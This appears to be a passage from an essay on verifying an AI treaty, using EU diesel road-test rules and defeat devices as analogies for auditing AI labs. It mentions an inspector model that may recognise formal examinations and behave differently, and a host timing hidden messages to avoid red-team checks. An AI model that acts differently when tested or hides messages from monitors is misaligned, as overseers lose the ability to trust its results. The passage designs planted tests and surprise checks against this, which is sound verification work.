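The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road test initially allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and this was due to fall to 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020 (ICCT, 2016). A later revision lowered the 1.5 multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, according to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*.

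Part of this tolerance is technical, because portable instruments on an open road give more variable results than laboratory tests. Bargaining probably explains some of the rest. ICCT's *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation* reports that the two figures rose during the rule-making, from 1.6 to 2.1 and from 1.2 to 1.5. A tolerated fault rate for AI audits would face similar pressure, which is another reason to measure the real rate before negotiating.

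Even so, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that models approved with the road test emit substantially less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. A loose limit under realistic conditions reduced emissions more than a strict limit in a test that cars could detect. The 2018 revision also extended road testing to cars already in use.

An AI agreement could use both ideas by publishing the pass marks and the kinds of test while keeping the dates and individual cases secret. Cankaya's design already does this for the host's records, since the monitor chooses which ones to audit only after it has the hashes.

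The inspector model also needs testing in use, since it may recognise a formal examination. The monitor could add ten planted violations a day to the 10,000 genuine records. After a year without a miss, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the inspector misses fewer than 0.08 per cent of violations like the planted ones. The monitor would place a sealed list of the planted cases in the auditing environment beforehand, and a simple program there would remove them from the verdicts before anything left the room, so that they didn't count against the host.

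Taps and enclosures should also face surprise tests. If a red team looks for hidden messages only in the week of installation, a host has a reason to wait until the following week to send them.

### Checking old records with new tools

Old evidence can become more useful as methods improve. The ICCT later compared results from about 1,400 controlled tests, which government authorities had run on diesel cars from before the 2017 rule, with a threshold for "suspicious" emissions based on how engines should behave. The results exceeded the threshold in 85 per cent of tests on cars built to the Euro 5 standard and 77 per cent of tests on early Euro 6 cars. This gives investigators a list of models to examine, though it does not prove that each car had illegal software.

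Cankaya wants AI records kept available for the same purpose. If the monitor replaces an inspector model because of a blind spot, the obvious records to recheck first are those the old model approved. Rechecking a sample of 3,000 from each past month would take less than a third of a day at the usual pace.

Late discovery has limits as a deterrent. A host that completes a banned training run in two months may already have what it wanted when a better inspector finds the evidence three years later. Cankaya accepts that penalties must come in time to matter. Long storage also costs money and gives thieves longer to steal the host's secrets.

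The parties would need to agree on how long the host must keep its records, perhaps five years, and to treat a missing record as a failed audit. Any new tool should pass its own acceptance test before it examines old records. It should also apply the rules in force when the host did the work. Otherwise, a monitor could use a stricter tool to classify work that was legal at the time as a violation.
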